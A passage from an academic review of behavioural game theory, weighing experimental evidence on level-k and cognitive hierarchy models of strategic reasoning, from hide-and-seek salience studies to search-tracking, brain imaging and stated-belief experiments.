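Crawford and Iriberri (2005), in *Fatal Attraction*, argued that the same choices show several steps of reasoning. If level-0 players chose at random, every box would be equally good for level 1 and every level above. Crawford and Iriberri assumed instead that level-0 players favour boxes that stand out. B stands out by its label and the two end boxes by their position, which leaves the third box as the least noticeable. Their model gives hiders and seekers the same level 0 and the same share of players at each level.

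The next table shows the resulting choices if the end boxes stand out most. A player who is indifferent between several boxes picks each with equal probability. The shares are Crawford and Iriberri's estimates, as quoted by Wolff in *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*.

| Level | Share of players | Hider picks | Seeker picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | Third box | First or last |
| 2 | 32% | B or third box | Third box |
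| 3 | 24% | Any except the third | B or third box |
| 4 | 25% | First or last | Any except the third |

With this mix of players, the model predicts that 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers choose the third box and that the seeker wins about 28% of the time. Its prediction for each box is typically less than two percentage points from the actual share.

The best evidence here for step-by-step reasoning is that hiders and seekers behave differently. In the level-k model, both roles start from the same level 0, so the difference comes entirely from the best replies. Equilibrium and QRE predict that hiders and seekers behave alike. Equilibrium fit slightly better than the level-k model when Crawford and Iriberri assumed that hiders dislike noticeable boxes and seekers like them. But the hiders' dislike had to be nearly twice as strong as the seekers' liking, and nothing in the theory explains why.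 When they estimated each model on one of six experiments and predicted the other five, the level-k model did better in 20 of 30 comparisons.

### Does the same level 0 work in other games?

Crawford and Iriberri already had the hide-and-seek data when they chose their level 0. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, asked whether a level 0 that works in one game also works in a closely related one. They gave 280 students rows of four or eight boxes in which one box was the obvious odd one out, such as "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike". Some students played hide-and-seek. Others played coordination games, in which both players win if they pick the same box, and discoordination games, in which both win if they pick different ones.

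The researchers could infer level-0 players' favourite box from the coordination games. In the level-k model, a level-1 coordinator picks the box that level 0 picks most often, a level-2 coordinator picks the same box as level 1, and so on. Most coordinators picked the odd box. If the model is right, the odd box must be level 0's favourite, and since the boxes are the same in every game, it should be the favourite in all of them.

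The model then predicts which levels pick the odd box in each role. For example, a level-1 discoordinator avoids it, and a level-2 discoordinator expects that and picks it.

| Role | Levels that should pick the odd box | Picked it, four boxes | Picked it, eight boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | All above 0 | 79% | 76% |
| Discoordinator | 2 and 4 | 23% | 15% |
| Hider | 3 and 4 | 15% | 9% |
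| Seeker | 1 and 4 | 28% | 25% |

In the last three rows, levels 1, 2 and 3 each appear once and level 4 appears three times. The average share picking the odd box across these three roles should therefore be at least a third, whatever the mix of levels. The observed average was 22% with four boxes and 16% with eight. Allowing for mistakes lowers the predicted minimum only to 31% and 28%. The observed averages are closer to the 25% and 12.5% that random choice would give.

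The prediction depends only on the mix of levels, so the number of boxes should not matter either, but discoordinators and hiders picked the odd box significantly less often when there were eight.

The test assumes that the mix of levels is the same in every role, so differences in the mix between roles could explain part of the failure. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues think such differences are unlikely to make the model fit, because in each of the three roles two of the four levels should pick the odd box. Their test applies only to the level-k model, though they think it is just as hard to find a level 0 for the CH model that works across games.

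They also questioned how much the original fit proved. The data could have shown 18 patterns, depending on which box was most popular with hiders, which was most popular with seekers, and which of the two was more popular. A level-k model with plausible shares of people at each level could have produced seven of them, so it had a good chance of fitting whatever the data looked like.

### Crawford's reply

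Crawford (2018), in *"Fatal Attraction" and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, rejects the assumption that level 0 must be the same in all these games. He argues that level 0 is naive in that it does not model how others respond to their incentives, but that even a naive person can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding.

He also thinks that coordination games often lead people to use a different kind of reasoning, called team reasoning. A player who reasons this way asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and "pick the odd one out" is an obvious answer. If players in these games think this way, their choices are not evidence about level 0, and the prediction of at least a third no longer follows.

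Crawford replies that counting the 18 patterns treats them all as equally likely. The rival theories cannot produce the observed pattern without special assumptions, so he finds it informative that a level-k model can. The newer data only partly support him. In the hide-and-seek games most like the originals, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues found that seekers again favoured the inner box that was not the odd one out, but hiders slightly preferred the end boxes.

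In his reply, Crawford keeps the steps but makes the model less general. He suggests looking for a hybrid of level-k thinking and team reasoning, and doubts that a general theory of what people notice is possible. Researchers would then have to know which kind of thinking a new game triggers, and what stands out in it, before they could use the model to predict anything. The experiment is therefore evidence against a single starting point for all games, but it is evidence against the steps only if level 0 must depend on the labels alone.

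### Measuring what stands out

In one experiment, Wolff tested the starting point by asking 405 people to click on one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, with no game attached. From left to right, the boxes got 21%, 38%, 35% and 6% of the clicks. The third box, which Crawford and Iriberri assumed to be the least noticeable, came a close second, and the last box was the least popular.

When Wolff used these measured shares as level 0 in the level-k model, the log-likelihood for the original hide-and-seek data was −1,635, compared with −1,641 for plain equilibrium and −1,564 for Crawford and Iriberri's version. Nearly all of the model's advantage over equilibrium disappeared. The estimated levels also became implausible, with 21% of players at level 1, nobody at level 2 and 79% at level 3.

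Wolff recovered most of the fit with a small change that let players who were indifferent between several boxes prefer the more noticeable ones, instead of choosing evenly among them. With a level 0 based on the guesses of people who had just played the game, the log-likelihood rose to −1,570. But neither version could explain choices in a discoordination game with the same four boxes, even when each person had her own measured level 0.

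In Wolff's measurements, people's guesses about what others would click on changed a little after they had played hide-and-seek, which supports Crawford's view that the game itself affects what stands out. Hiders and seekers gave almost the same guesses, as Crawford and Iriberri assumed. But the measurements are still evidence against the level 0 behavior their explanation depends on.

### Predicting level 0 from the payoffs

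In most experiments the options differ in what they pay as well as in their labels. Wright and Leyton-Brown looked for rules that predict level-0 play from the payoffs of any game, so that the researcher would not need a new assumption each time. A rule could not depend on what other players would do to raise their own payoffs. In 2016 they settled on four, each of which favours a particular kind of option:

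- the option with the highest possible payoff
- the option with the best worst case
- the option that can lead to the most equal outcome
- the option that would pay most if both players chose it, in games where both have the same options and payoffs.

Every option starts with the same base score, which represents random choice, and gains a fixed weight for each rule that favours it. A level-0 player then picks each option with a probability proportional to its total score. A rule that favours all the options equally is not counted.

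For example, in the 4×2 game from Costa-Gomes and colleagues' experiment discussed earlier, the column player's option L pays her 66, 14, 42 or 60, and R pays her 31, 55, 37 or 88. R has the highest possible payoff (88) and the better worst case (31 against 14), and it can lead to the most equal outcome, in which the players get 57 and 55. If random choice has half of the total weight and these three rules share the other half, L scores 0.5 and R scores 1, so a level-0 column player picks R two thirds of the time.

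*Level-0 Meta-Models for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, an earlier version of the work by Wright and Leyton-Brown, used five rules. In a model with noisy responses, replacing random level-0 play with the new level 0 made the unseen choices in a test jointly 100 million times as probable. Each test covered about 320 choices, so a typical choice became roughly 6% more probable. The gain was larger for the level-k and Poisson-CH models, which had predicted worse, and it nearly closed the gap between the models. Much of that gap had come from how well each model compensated for the inaccurate assumption that level-0 players choose at random.

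Modeling level-0 play more realistically did not reduce the estimated share of level-0 players. In the earlier version, their share rose from 33% to 44%. In 2016 it stayed at 37% with the four rules, but rose to 65% when the model also counted how well each option met a rule's standard. Wright and Leyton-Brown suspect that in models with random level-0 play, higher-level players had been standing in for a more realistic level 0.

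These results are evidence against random play as the starting point, and they make the label "level 0" misleading. Someone who looks for the option with the best worst case is thinking carefully about her payoffs, though she is not predicting what others will do. If two thirds of people reason this way, the steps explain less behavior but are still necessary. d'Eon and colleagues built a neural network that learned its own level 0, and it still needed at least one step of reasoning to predict well.

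The payoff rules cannot settle the argument about hide-and-seek, because all four boxes offer a hider the same possible payoffs. None of the rules favours any one box, so level 0 goes back to choosing at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown deliberately left out features of how a game looks on the page, although some of these had improved their predictions.

### Which payoffs people look at

Costa-Gomes and colleagues tested the steps more directly by recording what people looked at before they chose. They hid the payoffs in their 18 games behind boxes on a computer screen. Participants clicked to open the boxes one at a time, and could look as often as they liked but could not take notes. Camerer, Johnson and others had used the same method in bargaining games, where people whose searches came closer to the textbook way of solving the game also made offers closer to equilibrium.

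Different ways of thinking require different information. A level-1 player needs only her own payoffs, because she expects every choice by her partner to be equally likely. A level-2 player also needs her partner's payoffs, to work out what a level-1 partner would choose. A player who deletes her partner's dominated options needs those payoffs too, but she compares them pair by pair, while a level-2 player adds them up for each option.

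The researchers considered nine types. Four of them do not try to predict the partner:

- level 1
- an optimist, who goes for the highest possible payoff
- a pessimist, who goes for the best worst case
- an altruist, who goes for the highest combined payoff.

The other five are level 2, two types that delete dominated options (one for a single round, the other for two), an equilibrium type, and a sophisticated type that knows how people actually play. In the statistical model, a person's type determines what she looks up, with some error, and her type and look-ups together determine her choice.

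Based on choices alone, the largest groups were level 1, level 2 and the type that deletes one round of dominated options. When look-ups were included, levels 1 and 2 each accounted for nearly half of the participants. The type that deletes one round shrank because it makes much the same choices as level 2 but should search quite differently, and people's searches fitted level 2 better. Together, levels 1 and 2 made up between 65% and 90% of participants, depending on how far one trusts the assumed link between looking and thinking.

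This is some of the best evidence that people think in the steps the models describe, because it separates level 2 from a rule that leads to many of the same choices. It is still indirect, because the software recorded which numbers people opened but not how they used them. Searches also varied even more from person to person than choices did.

The evidence is also weaker for level 1 than for level 2. Someone who adds up her own payoffs in each row and picks the row with the largest total will search and choose exactly like a level-1 player, even if she has no belief about her partner. So for up to half of the participants, we cannot tell from the look-ups whether they took even one step of reasoning about another person.

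### Brain activity

Brain imaging is another way to tell whether people are thinking about others. In *Neural correlates of depth of strategic reasoning in medial prefrontal cortex*, Giorgio Coricelli and Rosemarie Nagel (2009) had people play beauty contests in a scanner, sometimes against other people and sometimes against a computer that picked numbers at random. They used the guesses to separate low-level players, who respond as if others choose at random, from high-level players, who expect others to reason.

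High-level reasoning was linked to more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that researchers associate with thinking about other people's minds. Activity there was also related to a measure of how well people's guesses would do in the game. These results support a difference in thought between level 1 and higher levels, and they fit the suspicion that many level-1 players are hardly thinking about others. But anyone who thinks about others, including someone who deletes dominated options, might use the same region, so the scans are weak evidence for the particular steps in the models.

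### Written messages between teammates

Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski had people write down their reasoning while playing a beauty contest in teams of two. Teammates simultaneously sent each other one message with a suggested guess and the arguments for it. Each then chose a number, and one of the two numbers was picked at random to count for the team, so both had a good reason to explain themselves clearly. The researchers sorted the arguments by level and noted what players above level 0 assumed about people who do not reason strategically.

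Wright and Leyton-Brown report that level-0 play in the messages differed significantly from random choice. Higher-level players imagined level-0 play that was very similar to what the actual level-0 players proposed. Between 20% and 42% of players were level-0 reasoners.

The messages support the idea that people think in these steps, since readers could recognise the steps in what people wrote. They count against the assumption that reasoning starts from random play, and against the common view that level-0 players exist only in other players' minds. But a message may be tidier than the thought behind it, because its writer is trying to persuade someone.

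Using a different method, Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman found no significant difference between level-0 play and random choice. They had people make a quick guess in a beauty contest and then revise it, with a random time limit so that early guesses could count, and they treated the early guesses as level-0 play. But an early guess may show only that someone has not had time to think, whereas Burchardi and Penczynski's level-0 players had finished thinking and still offered no strategic argument.

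Penczynski later used written messages in hide-and-seek games, with each team playing both roles. Crawford reports that people's levels carried over only to a limited extent from one role to the other. In Penczynski's fitted model, seekers reasoned at higher levels than hiders, whereas Crawford and Iriberri had assumed the same levels for both. These findings cast more doubt on giving each person a fixed level than on the idea that people reason in steps, since a person can take more steps in one role than in the other.

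### Do people act on the beliefs they state?

Both founding models assume that everyone above level 0 chooses the best response to their beliefs. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Georg Weizsäcker (2008) tested this in *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* by having subjects play 14 two-player games with three options each and state how likely they thought their opponent was to make each choice.

On average, people failed to choose the best response to their own stated beliefs in almost half of the games. They seemed to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when choosing. Random mistakes could not explain the mismatch, and asking people for their beliefs had little effect on their later choices.

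The most direct evidence against the steps comes from players' stated beliefs. A level-1 player should say that she expects random play, and a level-2 player should say that she expects level-1 play, but many people chose as if they were at a lower level than their stated beliefs implied. People may take a further step only when a question prompts them to. Their choices would then still come from a short chain of steps, but the belief behind a choice would not be something they hold and can report. Gill and Rosokha found similar evidence in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where many of their students fitted neither level when classified by beliefs as well as choices.

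### Do people expect one lower level or several?

In the level-k model, a player expects everyone else to be one level below her, while in the CH model she expects them to be spread over several lower levels. *Testing Cognitive Hierarchy Assumptions* (Fragiadakis, Kovaliukaite and Rojo Arjona, 2017) uses a game designed to show which of these beliefs people hold.

In one version, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 14 and receive that many points. A player gets 100 extra points if her number is exactly 3 below her opponent's, and 35 extra if the numbers are equal. Someone who does not think about the opponent picks 14. A level-1 player picks 11, and players at levels 2, 3 and 4 in the level-k model pick 8, 5 and 2. A level-1 player also picks 11 if she expects her opponent to choose at random, so the assumption about how level 0 plays matters less than usual.

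If a player in this game expects any mixture of these five numbers, her best choice is also one of the five, because any other number wins no bonus. A person who expects her opponents to reason in steps should therefore predict only these numbers, whatever mix of levels she expects.

Forty students played eleven such games without feedback. Of their choices, 70% fell on the numbers for levels 0 to 4, with level 1 the most common at 29%. Another 81 people, who did not play, predicted the choices of 20 of these students in each game. They stacked 20 boxes above the numbers they expected and earned more for every box that matched a real choice. On average, they placed 45% of their boxes on the level numbers, compared with about 24% expected by chance.

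Of the 81 participants, 39 predicted an unbroken run of levels starting from level 0. Six of them expected only level-0 players, and the other 33 expected at least two levels. For 16 of the 18 who expected three or more levels, a Poisson distribution described the relative sizes of their stacks of boxes better than equal stacks did. After placing a box on one level's number, people also tended to place the next on the same number or on the number one level up, although they earned nothing for doing so.

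These results favour the CH model's account of beliefs over the level-k model's. Hardly anyone can have expected everyone else to be at a single higher level, since the 42 people who did not fit the pattern spread their boxes even more thinly than the rest. Fragiadakis and colleagues think that these 42 expected others to choose erratically. The 42 were about as confident in their predictions as the others, and they placed more boxes on high numbers than they would have by placing them at random.

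The experiment supports stepwise beliefs but does not test whether people act on them, because the people who made predictions never played. Forecasting the choices of 20 strangers may also encourage people to think about how players differ, which choosing a number against one opponent does not. The limitation is serious because Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's subjects treated predicting and playing so differently.

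In the same game, a researcher can assign a player the wrong level even if the CH model is right. A player who expects only level-0 and level-1 opponents should pick 8 if fewer than about 38% of them are at level 0, and 11 otherwise. With τ at 1.5, a level-2 player in the CH model believes 40% of her opponents are at level 0, so she picks 11. A researcher using the level-k model would record her as level 1, although she has thought about two kinds of opponent.

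### Does a level-2 choice mean level-2 thinking?

Jin's sequential ring games suggest that people do not always think the way their assigned level implies. For about half of the people who had looked like level 2 or level 3, the level reflected what they expected of others, not how far they could reason. This is evidence against treating the level as a measure of reasoning ability, but not against the idea that people reason in steps.

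A researcher can also misjudge players by considering too few types. In *Identifying Predictable Players*, Daniel Fragiadakis, Daniel Knoepfle and Muriel Niederle had people play guessing games against strangers. They then asked the players either to repeat their earlier guesses or to give the best reply to those guesses. Anyone who can reply well to her own past guesses must understand the game and have followed a rule she can work out again. The researchers counted such people as strategic, whether or not their guesses matched a known type.

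The existing types, including the level-k ones, described about two thirds of the strategic people. The others reasoned consistently, but by rules that none of the listed models included. Costa-Gomes and Crawford's earlier experiment had hinted at this, because it found small groups of people whose guesses were similar to each other but fit none of the listed types.

Some people could repeat their earlier guesses but could not reply well to them. They probably used a rule of thumb without predicting what the other player would do, much like the level-0 players that Wright and Leyton-Brown describe. A model with only random level-0 players and a few higher levels does not describe either group.
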